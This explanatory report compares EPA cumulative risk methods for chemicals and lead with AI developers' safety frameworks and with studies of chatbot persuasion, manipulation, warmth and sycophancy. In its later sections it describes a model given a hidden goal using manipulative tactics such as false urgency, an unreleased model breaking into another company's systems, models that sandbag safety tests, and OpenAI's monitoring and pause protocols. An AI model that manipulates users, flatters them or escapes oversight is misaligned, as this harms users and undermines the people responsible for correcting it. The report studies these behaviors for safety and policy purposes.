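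Analysts rarely have studies of the exact combination they are assessing, so the second phase depends on assumptions. If chemicals act in the same way, analysts can add the doses after adjusting for potency, as the EPA did with organophosphates. If the stressors act independently but cause the same kind of harm, analysts combine the probabilities. For example, independent risks of 1 and 2 percent give a combined risk of 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or 2.98 percent, close to the simple sum of 3 percent.

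If stressors act independently and each has a threshold, exposures below those thresholds have a predicted effect of zero, no matter how many there are. Whether small, independent exposures add anything to the predicted effect therefore depends on whether thresholds exist.

Different kinds of harm are even harder to combine, because someone has to decide how much of one is equivalent to a given amount of another. One EPA screening tool treats exposure at a chemical's reference dose as equivalent to a cancer risk of 2.5 in 10,000. Another approach counts years of life lost or spent in poor health, which requires a weight for each illness. The EPA acknowledges that these are value judgments and suggests that assessors also report the risks separately when people disagree about the scale.

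A team may give its result in words instead of numbers, for example by ranking stressors as high, medium or low concern or describing how they probably interact. The framework deliberately covers questions that nobody yet has a method to answer, and the agency said identifying missing data might be the main product of many early assessments.

### The planning procedure of January 2025

The EPA's *Guidelines for Cumulative Risk Assessment Planning and Problem Formulation* (2025) replaced the agency's earlier planning guidance. The guidelines are not binding and cover only the first phase of an assessment. They recommend that a team decide early whether a cumulative assessment suits the decision at hand and whether the data, methods, time and money are available to carry one out.

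The procedure then has eight milestones. The EPA illustrates the statement of purpose with an imaginary Tribe that lives near two polluting facilities. The table continues that example through the remaining steps.

| Milestone | In the Tribe's case |
|---|---|
| 1. Initiating factors | Continuing air and water pollution from the two facilities |
| 2. Stakeholders | The Tribe, the facilities' owners and the regulators |
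| 3. Statement of purpose | To find out whether the pollution is affecting the community's health |
| 4. Fit for purpose | A check that the answer could inform a real decision, such as a permit |
| 5. Scoping summary | The pollutants, people, area and period to include; fish matters because it supplies half the Tribe's protein |
| 6. Conceptual model | A diagram running from each facility through air, water and fish to illnesses such as childhood asthma |
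| 7. Weight-of-evidence evaluation | A judgment of how well studies support each link in the diagram |
| 8. Analysis plan | The data, methods and outputs for the next phase |

A team can begin this process with known stressors and ask what they do, with an illness and ask what causes it, or with a vulnerable group and ask what threatens it. In each case the team draws the conceptual model, screens the stressors to a manageable number, and evaluates their effects.

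The guidelines suggest working in tiers to save effort. Tier 0 uses rough estimates that deliberately overstate exposure and hazard, and if the risk still looks low, the team can stop. Tier 1 adds an exposure estimate for every component, Tier 2 replaces assumptions with measurements, and Tier 3 simulates the range of exposures across a population, as the organophosphate assessment did. Stopping early is safe only if the first tier includes every stressor that might contribute to the same harm.

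The procedure is weakest at handling poverty and stress. EPA reports that few existing assessments show how to include stressors other than chemicals. It expects teams to treat these stressors mostly as conditions that alter a chemical's effect, and to describe them in words if they cannot be quantified. A stressor can therefore appear in the diagram without affecting the calculated risk.

### Cumulative risk and cumulative impacts

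Two months earlier, the agency had published a draft on a related idea, the *Interim Framework for Advancing Consideration of Cumulative Impacts* (2024). Cumulative impacts are broader than combined risk. They cover all of people's exposures, chemical and otherwise, and the effects on their health and quality of life. They include a community's existing burdens and the benefits it lacks, such as trees, clean water or safe housing. A cumulative risk assessment can be one input to a cumulative impact assessment.

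An older definition is closer to the gradual harm that AI may cause. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of their projects, cumulative impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over time.

The interim framework quotes the EPA's strategic plan, which says it is often easier to put an eighth industrial facility in a community that already has seven than in one that has none. Permits have typically not reflected the burdens a community already carries, so existing facilities have not reduced the room for new ones. Under the pesticide risk cup, each approved use leaves less room for the next.

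### Criticism from both sides

Industry critics say that unrelated stressors cannot be combined without strong assumptions. The EPA's screening tool supports their claim, since weighting cancer differently against other illnesses could change which neighborhood ranks worst. The objection is much weaker when analysts can observe the combined outcome directly. The 2003 framework cites models that doctors use to estimate a woman's chance of breast cancer over the next ten years. These combine her age at first childbirth, age at first menstruation and biopsy history without a common unit, because researchers derived them from studies of patients. Few neighborhoods have health records good enough for a similar model.

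Health and environmental groups complain that the EPA seldom assesses cumulative risk. In NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA's Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026), the campaigner Alexia Leclercq says that regulators have long examined each chemical and each facility separately. The head of Air Alliance Houston counts more than 500 polluting sources in her city. The Environmental Defense Fund makes a similar complaint about the EPA's reviews under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, and has published its own framework for widening them.

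Both criticisms can be right. An agency that has to defend its calculations in court has good reason to avoid combining stressors using contestable weights. But leaving a stressor out gives it a weight of zero, which is also an assumption.

### What has survived since 2025

The EPA still offers the full text of its *Framework for Cumulative Risk Assessment* and its *Guidelines for Cumulative Risk Assessment Planning and Problem Formulation* online. It updated the web page for the *Framework* in December 2025 and the page for the *Guidelines* in January 2026.

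Work on cumulative impacts has fared worse. President Trump revoked the 1994 order on environmental justice in January 2025, and the EPA closed its advisory council on the subject that March. The agency had commissioned the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review methods for assessing cumulative impacts. According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the EPA told them to stop work on November 14, 2025, so the prepublication version of their report is the final one. NYU Law and its partners filed a records request in May 2026 to find out why. In Louisiana, a federal court had already barred the EPA in August 2024 from imposing cumulative-impact requirements under civil rights law.

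Staff cuts may matter as much as withdrawn documents. EDGI's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025) describes internal plans to dismiss two thirds of the 1,500 employees in the agency's research office, where the coordinators of the 2025 guidelines worked.

Phthalates, chemicals found in many plastics, are a good test of what remains of the framework. Several of them disrupt reproductive development in laboratory animals, and the EPA proposed in 2023 to assess a group of them together. Moms Clean Air Force, an advocacy group, reports that the rules the agency completed in January 2026 cover only workers and certain environmental exposures, leaving out the general public. The rules therefore exclude much of what people encounter at home, though this doesn't prove that the EPA ignored combined exposure.

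### Lead: a limit without a safe dose

The National Research Council suggested in 2008 that the EPA assess lead, methylmercury and a group of industrial chemicals called PCBs together. All three can lower children's IQ, though through different mechanisms. The evidence for lead is unusually good because a single blood test captures exposure from paint, dust, water, soil and food, but the test cannot show which source the lead came from.

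Lanphear and colleagues (2005) pooled data on 1,333 children from seven long-term studies. They estimated that IQ fell by 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter (µg/dL), by 1.9 points from 10 to 20, and by 1.1 points from 20 to 30. Each extra microgram appeared to do more damage at low levels than at high ones. These are observational data, and children with more lead in their blood often face other disadvantages. The researchers adjusted for several, including the mother's IQ and the home environment, but such adjustments are never perfect. Even so, regulators could not identify a harmless dose from these results, and the EPA has never set a reference dose for lead.

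The EPA's health goal for lead in drinking water is zero, but that goal is not enforceable. Its 1991 rule therefore added an action level of 15 parts per billion. If more than a tenth of sampled taps exceed that level, the utility has to respond, for example by making the water less corrosive. In October 2024 the agency lowered the level to 10, starting in 2027, and told most utilities to replace their lead pipes within about a decade. The action level determines when a utility must do more, but unlike a reference dose, it does not imply that water just below it is safe.

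For outdoor air, the EPA decided in 2008 how much harm to tolerate and worked backward. It used an average loss of 2 IQ points among children living where the air just meets the standard. It estimated that each µg/dL of blood lead costs 1.75 points, and that each microgram of lead per cubic meter of air adds 7 µg/dL to a child's blood:

Allowed concentration = 2 ÷ (1.75 × 7) ≈ 0.16 micrograms per cubic meter

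The agency set the standard at 0.15, a tenth of the previous limit. The 1.75 and the 7 were scientific estimates with considerable uncertainty, but the 2 was a policy judgment.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a third kind of number, a reference value for lead in children's blood. The value has been 3.5 µg/dL since 2021 and marks roughly the most exposed 2.5 percent of children aged one to five. Doctors and health departments use it to decide whom to help first, and the CDC lowers it as national exposure falls.

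Bans probably did more than any of these numbers to reduce lead exposure. The United States removed lead from gasoline, household paint and food cans, and young children's average blood lead fell from about 15 µg/dL in the late 1970s to below 1. A ban is a bright-line rule against a gradual harm, and regulators can apply it without adding up exposures or identifying a safe dose. It works only where people can do without the source or replace it.

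### Why a few points matter

A loss of five IQ points would be hard to detect in one child, because scores can vary by that much from one test to another. Across a population it has a large effect at the extremes. IQ scores approximately follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below the mean, and about 2.3 percent of people score lower. If everyone loses five points, the mean becomes 95 and a score of 70 is only 1.67 standard deviations below it:

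| | Mean 100 | Mean 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Share below 70 | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Share above 130 | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Number below 70 per million people | 22,750 | 47,800 |

When average IQ falls by 5 percent, the number of people with an IQ below 70 more than doubles. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in 1985 that a small risk to very many people can produce more cases than a large risk to a few. Small rates of harm among hundreds of millions of AI users matter for the same reason.

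The calculation assumes that everyone loses the same amount. If a tenth of the population instead loses 20 points and the rest lose none, the average falls by only 2 points, but about 4.6 percent of people score below 70. That is almost as many as after the uniform 5-point loss, and more than the 3.1 percent after a uniform 2-point loss. To estimate how many people a harm pushes past a serious limit, researchers therefore need to know how it is distributed as well as its average size.

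### When individuals have thresholds and the population does not

Regulators have traditionally assumed that many carcinogens carry some risk at any dose, while other poisons are harmless below a threshold. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), the National Research Council argued that a population may have no such threshold even if every person in it does.

People differ in age, genes, health and diet, so their thresholds for harm differ. Most already have some exposure to similar chemicals, and many are in the early stages of a disease that the chemical could worsen. Some are therefore so close to their threshold that a small extra dose would push them over it.

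The effect of additional pollution depends on people's existing exposure. Suppose 1,000 people have thresholds for harm spread evenly between 20 and 120 units of a pollutant. If they have no other exposure, the first 20 units harm no one, so the population has a threshold. But if everyone takes in the equivalent of 30 units from other sources, 100 people are already past their thresholds, and each additional unit harms ten more. No additional dose is then harmless to the population, even though every individual still has a threshold.

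This weakens the case for assessing one source at a time. *The Role of Cumulative Risk Assessment in Decisions about Environmental Justice* notes that conventional assessments do not normally evaluate background exposures, yet in the example, background exposure is the reason there is no safe dose.

The Council proposed replacing the reference dose with a dose tied to a stated risk, such as one case in 100,000 people. Unlike a reference dose, a risk-based dose would give an estimate of how many people are harmed at that level or just above it, and it would let regulators compare the benefits of different limits. But someone would have to say openly how much harm is acceptable, as the EPA did with its 2 IQ points.

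*Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Noncancer Health Effects Is the Exception, Not the Rule* (Rhomberg et al., 2011) disputed the argument. The main disagreement is over whether a chemical adds to a process already under way. If it acts separately and the body fully repairs small amounts of damage, background illness does not bring anyone closer to the threshold, and the first 20 units in the invented example would again be harmless. The Council accepted that this could be true of some chemicals. Experiments seldom settle the question, because a study would need an enormous number of animals or people to distinguish a very small risk from none.

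The choice between the two assumptions can change a limit substantially. Moms Clean Air Force reports that the EPA is revising its assessment of formaldehyde, a known human carcinogen, to assume a threshold. The change would nearly double the exposure the agency considers safe.

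## Company safety frameworks: persuasion at OpenAI and manipulation at Google DeepMind

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer's own policy requires safeguards, regardless of how many people use the model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both have policies of this kind, but they have taken opposite approaches to one possible source of gradual harm, an AI system's ability to change people's minds. OpenAI stopped tracking this ability in April 2025, and Google added it to its own policy five months later.

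### How a capability threshold works

The process begins with a threat model, a description of how a severe harm could come about. In one threat model from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a person with basic technical training uses an AI system to make a known biological weapon. Under the threshold OpenAI derives from this, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.

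Tests then estimate how close a model is to that level. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. The company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find a way around refusals. It runs automated tests first, with the warning score set in advance, and experts may follow up with laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because better tools may later draw out more.

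Finally, a model at the High level must have safeguards against misuse before release. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders decide.

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the Critical level for the first time. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached it for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run and began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed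 that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The threshold therefore had consequences, although OpenAI applied it less strictly than "halt" suggests. Some Astra training continued under new controls while other work stayed paused. OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged which work met it, a freedom employers don't have with OSHA's noise limits.

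The larger difficulty is that the tests estimate the most a model could do for a determined user, while gradual harm depends on what the model usually does, how many people use it and how often.

### Five criteria and a slow harm

OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion as one of the categories in the first version of the framework. At the Critical level, a model could create content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. One level down, a model would be about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent".

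Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, dropped the persuasion category. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. The table applies them to an invented example, a chatbot that over many months leaves some of its users isolated and dependent on it.

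| Criterion | What OpenAI asks for | The chatbot that isolates some users |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm, enabled by advanced AI | Could pass: the path is easy to describe, though hard to prove |
| Measurable | Tests of ability that closely track the potential for harm | Probably fails: the harm depends on months of use |
| Severe | A plausible route to harm on the scale defined above | Could pass, if small harms count toward a total |
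| Net new | An outcome out of reach, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful: social media could already isolate people, but without a private conversation for each of them |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Severe harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Fails, unless the damage is permanent |

Gradual harms could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which doesn't require the harm to come from one event. Suppose 400 million people use the chatbot and it contributes to a grave injury in one user out of 100,000. That makes 4,000 injuries, enough to meet the definition. If instead each user lost $500 through slightly worse decisions, the damage would total $200 billion, which would also qualify. The harder problem would be proving that the chatbot had caused any particular case.

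The last criterion is the hardest for a gradual harm to meet. People do not feel such a harm at once, so it can qualify only if nobody can feasibly remedy it. Deafness from years of factory noise would probably qualify. A change of opinion or a habit of relying on a chatbot probably would not, since the user can stop using the chatbot and the company can alter it.

The reasoning behind this is sensible. If a company can undo a harm, it can wait for evidence and then correct its mistake, which it could not do after an engineered pandemic. But waiting works only if somebody is looking for the harm and finds it soon enough. A student can stop using a chatbot at any time but cannot get back the years of schooling or friendship they missed, so a harm that was reversible in its first month may be permanent by its third year.

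OpenAI says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need "solutions at a systemic or societal level", but it has not said which criterion persuasion fails. Version 2 also created "research categories" for abilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI included nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform on safety tests in these categories, but not persuasion.

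### Where OpenAI handles persuasion now

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now addresses persuasion outside that framework, through its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. It also supports a technical standard for recording where digital content came from, and state laws on the same subject. Most of these measures target people who set out to mislead the public, and they offer little protection to a user whom an ordinary assistant influences slightly every day.

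OpenAI also studies its models' effects on emotional well-being, which comes closer to addressing gradual harm. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced a test for emotional reliance, in which an AI grader checks the model's output for content that breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The test can catch a reply that urges someone to drop their friends, but not dependence that grows over many replies that each follow the policies. Since emotional reliance has no capability threshold, a poor score does not trigger the safeguards in the Preparedness Framework.

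*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, calls OpenAI's case for the change "entirely unpersuasive". Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but argues that no such response could cope with a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. He also argues that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. He is right about extreme persuasion, because a company that waits until a model has that ability will design its tests too late.

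His objection is weaker when applied to gradual harm. If OpenAI had kept the 2023 thresholds, it would have learned when a model became extraordinarily persuasive. But a modestly persuasive assistant that agreed with its user every day for a year would have stayed below those thresholds.

### The argument for a narrow framework

OpenAI defends its high bar in a footnote, saying that the bar is there so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude" and that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms. The concern is that tracking more categories would dilute that attention. Staff, computing power and executives' time are limited, and each tracked category adds tests to every major release and reports for the same small group to review.

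The Astra episode gives some idea of the resources a single threshold can require. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A company that responded this way to every sign of flattery would soon have too few people free to deal with a cyberattack.

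Lower levels with lighter duties might avoid that, but OpenAI's experience with them is discouraging. Its 2023 framework had "low" and "medium" levels, which the company removed because they had played no part in how it carried out the work.

Still, the argument assumes that the categories compete for the same resources, which is only partly true. Monitoring a model for cyberattacks takes engineers and a great deal of computing power, while testing persuasion mostly takes behavioral researchers and paid volunteers. Ranking harms by magnitude also gives no reason to ignore a harm that is small for each person but large in total. Concern about dilution is a good reason to give catastrophic risks the strictest duties and the first claim on resources, but a weak reason to set no threshold at all for slower harms. The EPA, for example, sets chronic limits for pesticides without making its acute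 limits any less strict.

### Google's manipulation level

Google introduced its harmful manipulation level in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17. A model reaches the level if, "over the course of interactions" with people, it can cause systematic and substantial changes in what they believe and do in "identified" high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google labels the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

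Google's procedure resembles OpenAI's. Google runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold designed to trigger before a model reaches the level. If a model does reach it, Google releases the model only after an internal body has reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In judging the risk, the body can consider whether other companies already offer similar abilities with weaker protection.

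Google also recommends how well developers should protect models at each level against theft. For manipulation, it recommends the same security as for weapons and cyberattacks. It does not recommend anything stricter because of the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" and the chance that society can defend itself. OpenAI gave similar reasons for removing persuasion from its framework altogether, whereas Google kept manipulation in its own.

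Version 3.1 also added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for "significant" harm that falls short of severe. Google has defined two so far, one for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and one for models that might evade basic human oversight. Manipulation has no lower level, though Google says it may add more levels as its analysis develops. A lower level would suit influence that is real but modest, and Google already applies lighter safeguards in that tier. OpenAI's unused "low" and "medium" levels suggest that such a tier helps only if reaching it obliges the company to act.

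### What the manipulation study measured

Google DeepMind has published its method for testing manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

Participants first recorded an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

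- The first group read flip cards that favored one side and had no contact with an AI system.
- The second group chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model. The model had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side, along with instructions not to invent information or deceive them.
- The third group chatted with the same model, which now had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics in pursuit of its hidden goal.

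Each chat had at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus (or the local equivalent) to a nonprofit. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. The nonprofits, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

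The researchers counted a belief as "strengthened" if the person moved further in the direction they already leaned, and as "flipped" if the person crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards had favored. The table lists the statistically significant differences.

| Topic | Strengthened beliefs | Flipped beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI groups above the cards | Both AI groups above the cards | Both AI groups above the cards for petitions; no difference for donations |
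| Finance | Highest with manipulative instructions, then with the hidden goal alone, then with the cards | Both AI groups above the cards | Both AI groups above the cards for staking the bonus; no difference for seeking advice |
| Health | Hidden goal alone did worse than the cards | Manipulative instructions did better than the other two | No difference |

A separate AI system searched the model's replies in the policy chats for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies when the model had manipulative instructions and in 8.8 percent when the model had only the hidden goal.

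A regulator could use the rate per reply to estimate exposure. The EPA multiplies the pesticide residue on a food by the amount people eat, and a regulator could similarly multiply the share of manipulative replies by the number a person reads. At 8.8 percent, a person who read 20 replies a day would encounter a manipulative tactic in nearly two of them on average.

But the study gives little reason to think that this number would predict harm. On public policy, the model instructed to use manipulative tactics did so in more than three times as many replies as the other version, yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two AI groups in what people believed or did. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative behavior does not consistently predict its success. A real difference may have been too small to detect. Both versions could also use ordinary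 arguments, which may account for most of the persuasion. Either way, counting manipulative replies does not yet provide a dose-response curve.

Results in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the American and British results were usually similar. A limit that Google derived from American volunteers could therefore be wrong for Indian users, and the experiments do not provide an uncertainty factor to account for the difference.

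The 8.8 percent figure is also weak evidence about everyday chatbots, because the researchers did not include a group that talked to an assistant with no hidden goal. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, King (2026) describes the experiments as simulated misuse and cautions that behavior in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behavior outside it.

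### Would the level catch slow influence?

Google's level could include gradual harm, since "over the course of interactions" could cover a year of conversations. Akbulut and colleagues had gradual harm partly in mind. They write that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society, which is one reason they accepted small effects as a warning sign.

The level looks better suited to deliberate misuse. Google files it under misuse, which it defines as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm. When users become more dependent on a companion chatbot because they enjoy it, there is no threat actor. The level also applies only to "identified" high-stakes contexts, so someone has to recognize a setting as high-stakes before the level covers it. Elections and investments are obvious candidates, but a nightly conversation about a user's marriage may never be identified as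 one.

Each person in the experiments had one session and gave a final opinion straight after it, so the results cannot show whether a chatbot's influence builds up over weeks, as the effect of organophosphates on rats did, or fades overnight. Single-dose studies in toxicology have the same limit. Google could test for cumulative influence under its framework's present wording by bringing the same people back for repeated sessions over a month.

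Under its framework, Google treats the risk from a model that reaches none of the levels as acceptable, and it considers the scale of a release only once a model has reached one. That order makes sense for weapons, because a model that cannot help to build one is harmless in that respect however many people use it. But when a model's influence on each person is weak, a large number of users may still make the harm severe. Google has other responsibility practices for risks outside the framework, but those practices do not include its thresholds.

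### Manipulation returns to OpenAI's rules

In May 2026, manipulation reappeared in a second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) presents this framework as an explanation of how the company meets new laws, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers harmful manipulation. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

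The new document lists four systemic risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but sets none for manipulation and calls its approach there exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defense than testing beforehand, because risks such as influence operations arise from how people use a model.

That reasoning suits gradual harm fairly well, since gradual harm also appears only in use. But whether monitors catch it depends on what they look for. OpenAI defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives election interference and coordinated campaigns as examples. Investigators trained to find groups of accounts working together would have no reason to notice one lonely person who talks to ChatGPT every night.

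The new document also sets much lower thresholds for severe harm than the 2025 version, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the harm has to arise from "a single incident". Four thousand deaths, each in a separate incident, would meet the 2025 definition but not the new one.

OpenAI has since begun rewriting the Preparedness Framework as models approach the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), which also reported that most of the text dated back to 2023. OpenAI's own announcement described changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training, but did not mention persuasion. On September 1 the company was still applying the April 2025 version to Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 18, arranges its safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment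 tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

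## Trials of repeated chatbot use

Akbulut and colleagues gave each volunteer one conversation, but other researchers have had the same people use a chatbot repeatedly. Most of these trials last two to four weeks and measure loneliness, attachment to the chatbot and contact with other people.

A pesticide dose is an amount per day over a number of days. For a chatbot, "dose" can mean at least three things. Intensity is how strongly the replies show a trait such as warmth or flattery. Frequency is how often and for how long a person talks to the chatbot each week. Duration is how many weeks or years the habit lasts. Researchers can set intensity by altering the chatbot, but frequency and duration are harder to assign because they depend on how people live.

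### Setting the dose of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the intensity of "relationship-seeking" chatbot replies in fine steps. Such replies include jokes, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of commitment to the user.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of example replies, one relationship-seeking and one formal, and used them to train one more list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector at a middle layer makes the warm kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the formal kind more likely. A multiplier, λ (lambda), sets the strength:

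steered values = original values + λ × steering vector

The model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, behaves as usual at λ = 0. At λ = 1 the researchers add the full vector, and at λ = −1 they subtract it. Their trials used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to ignore them. When the researchers simulated users who demanded a different style partway through a conversation, the scores of models working from written instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 for the steered model.

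In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations at different settings of λ. Warmth ratings rose linearly with λ, while coherence ratings hardly changed. The steering also raised the model's average score on tests of sycophancy, from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at +1.5. People who talked to the warmer versions probably received more agreement as well as more warmth, so the trials cannot fully separate the two.

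To place commercial products on the same scale, the researchers had an AI grader score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28.

### A month of short conversations

In the main arm, 2,028 UK adults signed up for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The sample mirrored the census on age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings. They also randomized the subject (personal and emotional matters, or debates on UK policy) and whether the chatbot had access to summaries of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who completed at least one session, 1,820 completed the last.

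The table compares people who talked to the warm versions (λ above 0) with people who talked to the cold ones (λ below 0). The scales run from 0 to 100, except in the last row.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | Stable |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm versions |
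| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |
| Emotional and social health | 0.00 and +0.04 standard deviations, not significant | Measured only at the start and end |

People liked the warm versions a lot at first but tired of them, and gradually came to like the formal versions more. Companies often train models on users' preferences within single conversations, so they may be selecting for a quality that people value less after a month.

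One weekly question measured separation distress by asking participants how far they agreed that they felt sad because the week's conversations were over. Distress rose by about 2 points a week across all groups. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, so it may reflect the approaching end of the trial more than a steady build-up.

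Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at 1, where the effusive replies seem to have put people off. Chemical regulators normally assume that a larger dose does at least as much harm as a smaller one, so they can protect people by lowering the dose. Here, a developer that reduced λ from 1 to 0.5 would increase attachment. The typical 2025 model was at 0.28, where making it slightly warmer would slightly increase attachment.

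The null result on health is more informative than many because the margins of error were narrow. For emotional health, the data are compatible with an effect of at most about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Conversations about personal and emotional matters had slightly worse results than policy debates, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers associate with addiction. They found this "dependency" profile in 23 percent of participants. By their estimate, one additional person develops it for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one. The figure is one in 11 when they compare emotional conversations with a warm version to policy debates with a cold one. The researchers classified people only by whether each trend went up or down, so someone whose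 liking fell by a point while their sadness rose by a point would count. The profile is an early sign to follow up, well short of a diagnosis.

### Why the two arms cannot be compared directly

A second arm of 1,506 people had one session of 30 to 40 minutes and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Comparing this arm with the four-week arm seems the obvious way to measure the effect of repetition. At the end, participants could leave at once or say goodbye to their chatbot, which took unpaid time. In the four-week arm, 44 percent said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session.

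But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two arms. Although both groups came from the same pool, people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may already differ from those who sign up for a single session. The difference in goodbyes could come from repeated use or from who chose to take part in each arm, so Kirk and colleagues describe the comparison as non-causal.

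The comparisons within each arm are sound. After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions were more interested in AI companionship than those who had talked to the cold ones, but after a single session there was no significant difference. This fits the idea that repetition matters, though a significant effect in only one arm is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison between one session and twenty.

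The problem also makes the small disadvantage for emotional conversations harder to interpret. Compared with the single-session arm, people who debated policy for a month ended with better emotional health, and people who discussed their feelings ended about the same. If that comparison is fair, emotional conversations did no harm but took the place of policy conversations that would have helped. But if the two groups of recruits differed to begin with, we can't tell from the trial whether emotional conversations were harmful or just lacked that benefit.

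### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

Because steering changed warmth and agreement together, a trial that varies only agreement is a useful complement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, held tone and formatting constant and varied how the chatbot responded to the user's views. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to four groups:

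- The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, agreed with users and supported their views.
- The neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second pass removed any remaining validation from its replies.
- The challenging version questioned users' views and offered counterarguments.
- The fourth group had no assigned chatbot and answered only the first and last surveys.

People in the three chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal situations, and the chatbot had no access to earlier conversations. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot's agreement is most likely to matter in such cases, so the effects may be larger than in everyday use.

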